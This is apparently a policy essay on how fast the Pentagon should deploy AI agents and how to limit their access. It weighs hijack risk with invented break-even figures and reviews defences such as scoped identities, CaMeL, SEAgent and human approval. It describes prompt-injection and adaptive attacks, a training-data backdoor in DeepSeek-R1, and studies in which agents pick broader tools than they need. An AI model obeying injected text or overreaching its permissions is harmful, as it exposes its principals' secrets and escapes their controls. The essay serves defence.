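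*DoD's AI Balancing Act* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025) gives a more balanced version of the argument, describing two risks in adopting a new technology. A military that overestimates AI may become overconfident and build weaknesses into its forces, while one that underestimates it may hand a decisive advantage to an opponent that adapts faster. The article argues that extreme scepticism favours "less scrupulous competitors" and that some warnings about military AI are overblown. As evidence, it cites a follow-up to tests in which language models escalated simulated crises, often to nuclear war. In the follow-up, simply telling the models to be cautious or consider de-escalation made them much less aggressive.

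This is a fair criticism of alarming tests that use off-the-shelf models, but it doesn't apply to prompt injection. In the crisis simulations, no adversary planted contrary instructions in what the models read, whereas an agent in real use may well face one. The article doesn't argue for dropping the safeguards, since it recommends independent checks on vendors' claims and a gradual introduction.

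Having fewer constraints also hasn't made China's military AI reliable. Scale, which wants readers to worry about China, admits that many Chinese systems "remain immature" and struggle with integration, a rigid command culture and unreliable domestic technology. It adds that Chinese forces have not fought a large war since 1979, when they fought Vietnam (the paper mistakenly says the Soviet Union). These weaknesses may not last, and Scale still thinks the trend is a reason to act quickly.

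This is the weakest of the proponents' arguments when applied to agents' permissions. Flournoy is mainly worried about limits on weapons, and an American decision to hold back a fully autonomous drone has little to do with whether a supply agent can read contract files. Limits on an agent's access protect American secrets from China, so giving them up because China has fewer scruples would help China. Flournoy also wants the Pentagon to speed up its use of "responsible AI", with stronger guardrails and better testing, and she warns that adversaries could corrupt American data.

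### Weaker security or better security?

Hegseth comes closest to openly accepting weaker security when he says that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* accuses his January memorandum of treating safeguards as liabilities and measuring success by the rate of adoption. The second charge is only partly fair, since Hegseth also wants to measure what AI does for the mission. However, his memorandum has no comparable measure of security.

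Other officials say they want both speed and security. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, is overhauling the ATO process to replace periodic reviews with continuous monitoring that shows threats as they appear, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*. If the overhaul works, approvals will be faster and officials will know more about each system. If the department removes the old reviews before the monitoring is ready, approvals will be faster but security will suffer.

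The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, makes the fullest case for speed through better security in *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (Mahmood, 2026). The paper quotes the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which said that worries about agent security "hinder adoption today" in federal agencies. Officials have good reason to refuse an agent if they can't tell whether it is safe, and clear standards would give them grounds to approve it.

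Mahmood accepts most of what the critics say about the threat. He describes how a lone Western researcher cheaply planted a backdoor in the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 by placing text in public code repositories, which DeepSeek then used for training. If one person could do that, he argues, Chinese intelligence could do far worse to an American model. He also shares AI Now's doubts about human approval. AI Now would keep agents out of national security, but Mahmood wants to use them with least privilege, isolated environments for running code, tamper-resistant logs, and cheaper, trusted models that monitor the agents and flag odd behaviour to a human.

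Mahmood's claim that insecurity slows adoption fits cautious civilian agencies better than the Pentagon, where staff have built agents by the hundred thousand without waiting for security standards. Better security there would mainly make existing agents safer rather than speed up adoption. Mahmood suggests that the Pentagon refuse to buy AI from developers who don't meet strong standards against poisoning, and Congress has already told it to draw up a security framework for AI contractors. But as he points out, Congress set no deadline, whereas Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release.

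## When does extra access cost more than it brings?

Proponents of speed mostly discuss the value of access, while critics discuss the harm a hijack could cause. A simple calculation puts both on the same scale. Its numbers are all invented, so it can't be used to decide whether a real agent should have a particular permission, but it shows which facts the two sides would have to agree on.

### A break-even calculation

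Suppose the officer's full login adds V to the supply-planning agent's annual value, and the chance that an adversary hijacks the agent during the year is q. A hijack causes the owner a loss of L. It also benefits the rival, which counts as a further loss of G because an advantage for one military is a disadvantage for the other. The login's net value is V − q(L + G), which is zero when q = V/(L + G).

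If V is 10, L is 100 and G is 50, the break-even chance of a hijack is 10/150, or about 6.7% a year. If the chance is higher, the officer should take the login away from the agent even if nothing can replace it.

If the adversary makes n independent attempts a year, each with a chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is q = 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 1,000 attempts and p at 0.01%, q is 9.5%. The expected loss is then 14.3, which makes the net value of the login about −4.3.

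If the officer gives the agent a narrower account that keeps 90% of the value and cuts L + G from 150 to 30, the net value is 9 − 2.9, or about 6.1. If the account takes three months to set up, the net value in the first year is three-quarters of that, or about 4.6.

If attacks succeed a tenth as often (p = 0.001%), q is only 1.0%, and the full login's speed outweighs its extra risk. The full login then nets 8.5, compared with 6.5 for the delayed account.

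| Net value in the first year | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Full login at once | −4.3 | 8.5 |
| Narrow account at once | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| Narrow account after three months | 4.6 | 6.5 |

The full login and the delayed account come out equal when p is about 0.0026%, or one success in 39,000 attempts. Two officials who agree on every other number could reach opposite conclusions if their estimates of p fall on opposite sides of that value.

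They could also disagree about reach or delay. If a hijacker could still do 100 worth of damage through the narrow account, that account would lose money at p = 0.01% too. At p = 0.001%, the narrow account would be the better choice if it took a week to set up instead of three months. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that delays like this are avoidable, because an agent's task arrives as text and software can work out the necessary permissions immediately.

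The owner bears the delay once but the risk of a hijack every year. At p = 0.002%, the full login is the better choice over one year but the worse one over two. An official whose budget depends on this year's results would therefore tend to choose the full login too often.

### Are the attempts independent?

Real attempts tend to succeed in clusters, as the tests of Claude Opus 4.6 showed. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), which analyses a public contest in attacking an email assistant, also suggests this. Against one type of defence, successful teams needed 89 attempts on average before their first success, with a standard deviation of 426. If every attempt had the same small chance of success, the standard deviation would be about equal to the average. Some teams evidently succeeded quickly while others took thousands of tries. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found that repeated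 attempts were close to independent, but it tested only one small open model.

Clustering the vulnerability in a few agents helps the defender if the average success rate per attempt stays the same. Suppose one agent in twenty is vulnerable, each attempt against it has a 0.2% chance of success, and the other agents are immune. The average is still 0.01%, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds against an agent picked at random drops from 9.5% to 4.3%. The full login then nets 3.5 instead of −4.3, though the delayed narrow account does better, at 5.8.

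Adaptive attackers push q back up. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents and found that allowing up to 64 attempts per task raised the attacker's success rate from at most 4% of tasks to between 31% and 95%. The attacker beat all seven agents on 28% of the tasks, so the Pentagon couldn't reliably spread its risk by buying models from several companies.

An attacker may get far fewer than a thousand attempts at an agent on a classified network, because outsiders can't reach it by email. Anthropic also points out that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. If the agent is unclassified and reads email, the attacker can probably make more than a thousand attempts, since one message can be sent to a thousand inboxes.

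### Losses that don't average out

The calculation treats a 1% chance of losing 1,000 as equal to a certain loss of 10. That is reasonable for stolen passwords but much less so for the names of intelligence sources, because several years of benefits from the extra access can't make up for exposing those names.

In 2004 JASON, a panel of scientists who advise the Pentagon, proposed that the government decide how many secrets of each kind it could tolerate losing in a year, and then share information right up to that limit (Secrecy News, *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System*, 2004). JASON thought that minimising risk was "the wrong metric", since an organisation that accepts no risk can't operate at all.

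The rule gives proponents a good reason to reject demands for perfect security, but it also gives critics a limit that a large benefit can't override. If the government could accept at most a 1% annual chance of exposing its sources in one country, it would have to refuse the full login at p = 0.01%, while a login at p = 0.001% would only just meet the limit.

Detection reduces some losses but not others. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) separates preventing a compromise from limiting how long it lasts, and a single figure for L hides that distinction. Suppose half of the 150 is lost within minutes, when the agent copies the files, and the rest builds up evenly over a year as the intruder reads new ones. If the owner discovers the hijack after a month, the total falls to about 81, and the full login nets 2.3 at p = 0.01%. Early detection would help a lot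 with readiness data, but it wouldn't undo the theft of a list of sources.

If a lead in military AI compounds, as proponents argue, a three-month delay loses more than a quarter of a year's value. At p = 0.01%, the head start would have to be worth an extra 8.9 for the full login to beat the delayed account, which is almost as much as the login contributes in a year. That extra value counts only if staff couldn't have gained the same experience with a narrower account.

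Pricing each permission separately is a further simplification, because the danger often comes from combinations, such as reading contract files and sending email. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes charging an agent for extra permissions out of a limited budget. The price rises if the agent has already handled outside material, seen sensitive data, or been able to send data out or change records. In the paper's example, one of these conditions multiplies the price by 1.5, two multiply it by 3, and no budget allows all three. The paper doesn't show that the scheme works in practice.

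### How much should an owner spend on security?

Economists have studied a similar question since 2002, when *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb) modelled how much a company should spend to protect a set of data. In the model, the expected loss is the chance of an attack, times the chance that it succeeds, times the damage. Spending lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, but each extra dollar helps less than the last. The company should stop when another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss. For two broad families of assumptions about how quickly the returns diminish, the best amount never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss.

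At p = 0.01%, the full login's expected loss is 14.3, so the ceiling is about 5.3. Switching to the delayed narrow account reduces usefulness by 3.25, which is under the ceiling. At p = 0.001%, the expected loss is only 1.5 and the ceiling is about 0.55. Switching to a narrow account with no delay reduces usefulness by 1, well over the ceiling, yet the table shows that this account is still better than the full login by 0.2. The rule fails here because Gordon and Loeb assumed that a company can buy security in small amounts, while switching accounts is a single step that removes 80% of the expected loss.

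Their analysis also shows that the most vulnerable data isn't always the best place to spend money, because protecting it can cost too much for too little benefit. If nobody can make an agent resist injection at a reasonable price, it may be sensible to leave the agent as it is and remove its access to sensitive data.

Gordon and Loeb wrote that their model was "not intended to cover protection of national/public assets" or other potentially catastrophic losses. They also left out first-mover advantages and risks that affect several data sets at once. All of these matter for military agents, so the 37% ceiling is a poor guide to the Pentagon's security budget.

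Later work suggests that the original model can set security spending too low. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) describes a revised version that counts damage to people outside the company, which raises the spending ceiling by up to 37% of that damage. In the calculation above, an office that ignored G would calculate a net gain of 0.5 from the full login at p = 0.01%, instead of a loss of 4.3.

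*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who decides how much effort is worthwhile. The defender's best choice may then be to spend as much as the entire potential loss. For agents, n probably rises with G, because China has more reason to attack an agent that can open a whole intelligence archive. This supports the critics' claim that, beyond some point, harm grows faster than usefulness.

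### Why rivals take too much risk

Even if both countries would be better off with narrower permissions, competition may push them to grant broader ones. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled this problem for teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures the enmity between teams.

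When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, where e is the enmity between teams. But the cut also makes disaster slightly more likely if the team would have won anyway, which happens half the time with two teams. The gain and loss balance when s = µ / (e × number of teams). With µ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and face a 50% chance of disaster, while five teams face an 80% chance. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the chance of disaster to zero.

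This kind of disaster leaves every team with nothing, but a leak can benefit a rival. If China hijacks an American agent, China gains. That should make each country more careful than the teams in the model. However, the people who choose an agent's permissions may not bear the loss. A Pentagon team can win funding by deploying quickly, while a leak might mostly harm an intelligence agency elsewhere. The race that matters may then be between American offices competing for money.

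Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and the same values of µ and e, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if both know each other's capability. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can speed up or pause as safety research advances. When tied, they pause if they are only slightly ahead of what is safe, but race if they are far beyond it. By contrast with Armstrong's result, hidden capabilities make this restraint harder to sustain, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). It is therefore unclear whether the United States and China would be more careful if they knew more about each other's agents.

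Believing that one is losing may also encourage unsafe choices. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who fell behind in a simplified race turned to unsafe development. Under the rules described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), unsafe development earned more in every round but built up a risk of a setback that only the winner faced. A game is weak evidence about defence officials, but constant warnings that China is about to win could plausibly have a similar effect. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes rivals more likely to race too.

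### What has anyone measured?

Researchers have measured p in detail, but it depends on the attacker as much as on the AI model. Anthropic reports that when Gray Swan trained its automated attacker for longer, the share of attempts that succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in the same 40 coding scenarios rose from 2.7% to 90.9%. An extra safeguard that checks material before the model acts on it lowered the 90.9% to 18.2%. Both versions of the attacker had practised on the test scenarios, so a foreign intelligence service would probably succeed less often. However, nobody has published a measurement of attacks on a military agent made without such practice.

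Ordinary testing can't easily establish rates as low as the ones in the table. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, warned that 6,000 failed attempts on one AI assistant were no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker. Even if all the attempts were independent and equally skilled, 6,000 failures in a row would show only that p is probably below 0.05% (with 95% confidence). If p were 0.05%, 1,000 attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one success. To show with the same confidence that p is below the 0.0026% crossover, testers would need about 116,000 failures in a row.

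The values of n, V, L and G are mostly guesses. The Pentagon may know how many attempted injections it has caught, but not how many it has missed. Officials have described large time savings from agents without publishing the data, and past espionage gives only a rough idea of how much damage a hijack would do.

Some indirect evidence supports the assumption that a narrow account keeps 90% of the value. Parkinson and colleagues cite a security vendor's finding that accounts on cloud systems used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site for sharing code, had more permissions than they needed. However, an unused permission might still be valuable in an emergency, and neither figure comes from military agents. There is also no reliable figure for the delay, since Carroll found no baseline even for how long ordinary security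 approvals take. The Pentagon could fill both gaps fairly cheaply by logging which permissions its agents use and timing how long narrower accounts take to set up.

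## Can agents be deployed quickly without broad access?

In the break-even calculation, the narrow account kept 90% of the full login's value but could take three months to arrange. Real agents might lose more than 10% of the value, or wait much less than three months, depending on how their owners limit them. Researchers have tested several ways to limit agents, with mixed results, and Western security agencies have issued detailed advice.

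### The Five Eyes advice

The NSA helped write the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued in May 2026. The agencies sort the dangers of agents into five kinds. Privilege risks come from excessive access. Design and configuration risks include checking an agent's rights only at start-up, which lets an attacker use an approval that should have lapsed. Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted, for example by turning off security updates to maximise uptime. Structural risks arise when connected agents pass errors or malicious instructions to one another. Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which agent in a chain caused a wrong payment.

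The agencies use their hypothetical procurement agent to illustrate privilege risk. The example also involves most of the other kinds of risk, partly because other agents come to trust whatever the procurement agent does. Narrower access wouldn't correct the other faults, but it would limit the damage from all of them.

The agencies advise organisations to limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them "broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems". The Pentagon isn't following the advice on tasks. GenAI.mil handles sensitive but unclassified information, and the Agent Network project covers campaign planning. According to a page that Google sponsored on Defense One, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, expected staff to build a handful of agents with Google's tool, but they built more than 40,000 in the first week. Graham reports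 that the department's top AI officer answered calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". That may be a good reason to keep developing AI, but it has little bearing on whether an agent needs access to its builder's mailbox.

The advice on tasks is too strict for a military if taken literally. Even stock levels can be sensitive, so the advice might rule out the supply-planning agent despite its narrow account. But the agencies don't seem to mean it literally. They recommend human approval before an agent deletes critical records or sends data out of a network, which would hardly be necessary if agents did only low-risk work. They also suggest widening an agent's access in stages, and link their caution to how immature security practices and standards currently are.

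The advice to limit agents' access is much easier to follow than the advice to limit their tasks, because an agent can do a sensitive job with narrow permissions. The Pentagon could therefore limit access even if it rejects the limit on tasks.

### Separate identities and expiring permissions

To give an agent its own identity, an administrator registers it, issues it a cryptographic key and attaches a short list of rights to that key. Each database then checks the key and refuses any agent that isn't on the register. The agent no longer inherits access to the officer's mailbox, its actions appear under its own name in the logs, and the administrator can cancel its key without locking the officer out. Most of the extra work is in setting up and maintaining accounts, and the agent itself should run about as fast as before. But an attacker can still use a hidden instruction to make the agent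 misuse whatever rights it has, and a thief who copies the key can pose as the agent.

An agent's documented permissions also have to match what it can actually do. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents in 13 configurations to see which of 599 outcomes each could bring about, such as reading a credentials file or deleting a file outside its workspace. OpenCode's planning mode restricts ordinary file editing, but the agent could still bring about the same 537 outcomes as in its normal mode because it could type commands into a shell, a text interface to the operating system. The planning mode in Google's Gemini CLI removes the shell, and only 76 outcomes remained possible. An official who knew only that both agents were in "plan" mode could badly misjudge the risk.

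Permissions can also expire. The agent receives a credential when its task begins, loses it when the task ends, and has to request any extra access when it needs it. A stolen credential therefore becomes useless within minutes or hours, and forgotten agents lose their access. Expiry does not stop an attack that arrives during the task, such as instructions hidden in a delivery notice. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of leading AI developers, notes that permissions that lapse after every task are awkward for recurring work, such as updating a calendar each day. For the supply-planning agent, software could issue a new credential automatically each morning, but an attacker who missed one run could then wait for the next.

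### Agents that choose broader tools than they need

An agent may use excessive permissions even when no attacker is involved. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three tools with narrow rights and three with broad rights, any of which could do the job. For example, an agent answering a question about a calendar might choose between a tool that reads only the calendar and one that also opens email and files. The researchers made the narrow tools fail temporarily, with errors such as a lost connection, and recorded whether the agent used a broad tool within five turns while a narrow one was still untried.

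Six of the 11 models overreached by picking a broad tool in more than 30% of tasks, and the small open model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Temporary failures had a large effect. GPT-5.2 picked a broad tool straight away in only 5 tasks, but it switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. Among models from companies that supply GenAI.mil, Google's Gemini 3 Flash overreached in 13% to 24% of tasks, depending on the subject, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast in 30% to 47%, though the military may use newer versions.

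General safety training didn't solve the problem. Training two models to refuse harmful requests made them much safer on a standard test of harmful behaviour, but one then chose broad tools more often (60.7% of the time, up from 50.4%). A security instruction in the prompt to prefer narrow tools and retry before escalating helped less once tools began to fail. Further training on the choice of tools worked better, cutting how often Qwen3-8B chose broad tools from 64.9% to 27.0%. The model kept at least 99% of its scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool use.

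A rate of 27% is still far too high for an agent that works near secrets. It is safer not to give the agent the broad tool at all. The study makes this look easier than it is, because every narrow tool in it was designed to be sufficient once the errors cleared. In real work, the broad tool is sometimes the only one that works.

### Rules outside the model

Many defences try to recognise malicious text, either with a filter or by training the model itself. Filters are popular partly because they are quick. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured several filters with which an agent took about as long as an unprotected one, or less.

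Many of these defences have done well on fixed tests and then failed against attackers who adapt. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attackers who knew the defence and adjusted to it beat most of them more than 90% of the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that did well on fixed attacks, though the 40 test cases were chosen for their vulnerability.

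*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine set-ups, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only defence that held was ordinary code that checked each answer before the user received it, and it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Such a check works best when the exact text to block is known in advance, as with a password. It would probably miss a description of a troop movement that the agent had reworded.

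Ordinary code can check an agent's actions as well as its answers. It sits between the model and the tools, compares each request with written rules and blocks any that break them. Instructions hidden in a document can't override these rules, because the code doesn't interpret prose. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system, SEAgent. It uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy, rather than each file's owner, sets the limits.

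People first label every tool, with help from a language model. The labels cover what the tool acts on, how sensitive it is, how trustworthy its output is, and whether it reads, writes or runs something. While the agent works, SEAgent maps where information has flowed. One rule blocks any path from an unvetted outside source to a tool that can change something important, so the supply-planning agent could not place an order after reading a supplier's notice. Another rule stops the agent from sending email after it has read highly sensitive personal data.

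Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as banking and office work. Attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. Its rule checks took a few thousandths of a second. On ordinary tasks with two tools, SEAgent made the right tool calls 71% of the time, compared with 79% for the unprotected agent, but it did slightly better on tasks with one tool or with three or more. In a separate test with its memory component switched on, SEAgent averaged 68% against 73% and took up to about three times as long.

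The perfect security score depends on correct labels. SEAgent raised two false alarms, both because its labels marked Wikipedia as unvetted. Ji and colleagues suggest marking it as trusted in real use, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so that change would give attackers a way in. SEAgent also allows any action that no rule covers. Its designers assume that agents exceed the permissions a task needs only when an attacker prompts them, which Yang and colleagues' results contradict.

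Those attacks were also fixed in advance. Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on a similar system called Progent, which checks each tool call against privilege rules. Progent cut the average success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The test used one small model and one attack template, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

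*INFUSE* (2026) reports much worse results. It tested two rule-based controls on agents that worked through a shell and found no clear security gain from either. One of them, an adaptation of Progent, also cut completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. The shell probably explains much of this, since a rule about which tools an agent may use has little effect when one tool can do almost anything. The paper limits its conclusion to its own adaptations. The only added defence that clearly helped in the same test was a specially trained model, Meta-SecAlign. However, in an earlier study described by Narisetty and colleagues, adaptive attackers beat that model 96% of the time.

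Enforcement inside the operating system may suit such agents better. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes Argus, which usually stops only the process or connection that breaks a rule and lets the agent look for another way to finish. Argus lowered task completion by an average of just 0.7 percentage points. *LivePI* (2026) reports that a two-layer defence with a rule-based gate added little friction across 123 tasks, but this result may be misleading because the defence's custom rules didn't cover many of the tools those tasks used.

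### Tracking where information came from

Another approach limits what outside text can influence. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, introduced CaMeL, a system that splits the work between two models. One model sees only the user's request and writes a small program to carry it out. The other reads outside documents but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each piece of data came from and checks that record before using a tool. A hidden paragraph in a delivery notice therefore can't add a step that emails the contract files.

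This protection made agents slower and less able to complete tasks. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. *AttriGuard* measured delays 10 to 100 times as long as those of an unprotected agent. The 77% figure was measured with OpenAI's o3, which is long out of date, so the gap in completed tasks may be different today.

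CaMeL protects the plan better than the data that goes into it. Ji and colleagues asked a CaMeL agent in a simulated smart home to grant door access to the owner's daughter, whose ID was in a recent message. An attacker had added a different ID to the message. The agent followed its plan exactly and gave the attacker access. At the air base, a false quantity in a delivery notice could get into an order in the same way.

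In *Conflux* (November 2026), Buckley and Schroeder de Witt published a rule that addresses this problem. An agent may take an action only if everyone whose information influenced that action has permission to take it. The officer may order parts but the supplier may not, so the agent can't place an order once it has read the supplier's notice. The software doesn't need to judge whether the notice is malicious, but an honest notice blocks the order too. An agent can sometimes avoid this by placing routine orders before it reads the notices, or by reading them in a separate session.

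Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that the rule prevents agents from exceeding the permissions of the people who influenced them, if five assumptions hold. The most demanding is that the system must record every influence. If an attacker controls a mail gateway and holds back one message, the record lists only honest authors and the proof no longer applies. The proof also doesn't cover messages or the theft of data, which is a serious gap for an agency worried about espionage. If the author of a document is unknown, the rule blocks every action it covers, so an agent that read a captured foreign document might be able to do little afterwards except report to its user.

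Better records of who wrote each document allow the agent to do more. The researchers simulated 351 cases, of which 208 contained a task that an agent could complete safely and 48 contained an action that it should not take. Checking only the permissions of the person who made the request let through all 48 bad actions. When the system also considered everyone who might have written each document, it stopped all 48 but wrongly blocked 35 of the 208 safe tasks. With verified authors, it stopped all 48 and completed all 208. The simulations did not use a language model, and the available runs with real agents involved only reading data, so how much Conflux would hinder agents' work in practice is still unknown.

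### When should a person approve?

The Five Eyes agencies want a person to approve actions that are hard to reverse or where a mistake would do serious harm, and they want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. Approval can stop a hijacked agent from deleting records or sending out a file even if every other control has failed. However, it takes up staff time and works only while staff are paying attention.

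The number of approval requests depends heavily on the agent's settings. In Chen and colleagues' test, Gemini CLI could produce 552 of the outcomes. Its default mode needed the user's confirmation for 473 of them, and its most permissive mode for only 7. If the supply-planning agent requested 40 approvals each morning and the officer spent 30 seconds on each, reviewing them would take 20 minutes and encourage the careless approvals that AI Now and the Frontier Model Forum have warned about.

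Removing all approvals may add little to what an agent can do. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, could bring about 597 of the 599 outcomes in its two cautious modes and all 599 with full access. In the cautious modes, 279 outcomes needed a second participant, either a person or an AI reviewer. With full access, Codex could bring about every outcome alone, which saved waiting time.

Approvers also need to see the action itself. A hijacked agent that writes its own requests could describe a stolen contract as a delivery form. The software that carries out the action should therefore show the approving officer the actual file and recipient.

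### Permissions for the supply-planning agent

Combining these controls might give the air base's agent the following permissions. The details are invented.

| Action | What the agent may do | For how long | Who approves exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read stock data | See part numbers, quantities, usage and delivery times in the parts database | 30 minutes each morning | Owner of the database |
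| Read delivery notices | See the part, quantity and date, which ordinary software extracts | The same 30 minutes | Owner of the database |
| Read email, contracts or shared drives | Nothing | Not applicable | Owner of the material, for one named item and one hour |
| Write | Create one draft list in a folder that only the officer can open | The same 30 minutes | Officer's supervisor |
| Remember | Save nothing between runs | Not applicable | Officer, for one figure with an expiry date |
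| Send | Tell the officer that the list is ready, in fixed wording | Once each run | Security officer, for one message to one recipient |
| Place or change orders | Nothing, because the officer places them | Not applicable | Nobody |
| Run code, edit logs or change its own permissions | Nothing | Not applicable | Nobody |

Under a useful test described by the Frontier Model Forum, no higher-risk agent should combine private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders. The supply-planning agent has private data and a small amount of outside content, but it can contact only the officer. Removing the free text from delivery notices also removes most places to hide an instruction.

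If the officer asks why a part is late, the agent needs an exception to its usual access limits. The officer selects the supplier's email and lets the agent read it for an hour. The agent suggests an explanation, but the officer writes the reply to the supplier, so the agent can't reveal when the aircraft are leaving. If the answer might be in a contract, the contracts office has to approve access to that one file. Each exception ends automatically.

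The agent would still repeat a false stock figure from the database. It would also be less useful in some ways. If a supplier writes in free text that pumps now come only in boxes of ten, the agent won't see it, and the officer will have to correct the order.

### Would narrow permissions bring back the old delays?

Somebody has to write and approve a list like this for every agent. If reviewers spent half an hour on each of 100,000 agents, that would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 people working for a year. Many officers would have to wait, and some would go back to using their own logins or personal accounts. The workload, delays and workarounds are a strong objection to reviewing every agent separately.

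Reusable permission templates could avoid most of the work of setting up each agent's access. For example, one template might let an agent read one database, draft one document and send nothing outside the office. A security team tests the template once. A logistics officer then chooses it and enters the name of a parts database. Software checks that the officer may use that database and sets up the agent's account within minutes. A person reviews only the requests that don't fit any template.

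Suppose that 50 templates take 40 hours each to approve, and that 5% of the 100,000 agents still need half an hour each of individual review. The total is 4,500 hours, compared with 50,000 if every agent were reviewed individually. On these invented figures, templates save time as long as fewer than 96% of agents need individual review.

Templates suit routine office work best. An agent that looks for connections across an intelligence agency's holdings wouldn't fit a template. But there should be few such agents, and each could do enough harm to justify a slow review. A template is also safer to reuse than an ATO under reciprocity, because it fixes the agent's access as well as its software. However, a mistake in a template affects every agent built on it, and busy staff will be tempted to choose the broadest one.

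GenAI.mil partly tests this idea. Checking a platform can take months, as it did with ChatGPT, but building agents on an approved one is fast, as the first week of Google's tool showed. Without figures on those agents' access or on set-up times for narrower accounts, it is unclear whether narrow templates are faster than case-by-case review. The department could find out by giving templates to some offices, reviewing each agent individually in others, and comparing set-up times, the number of exceptions and the work the agents complete.
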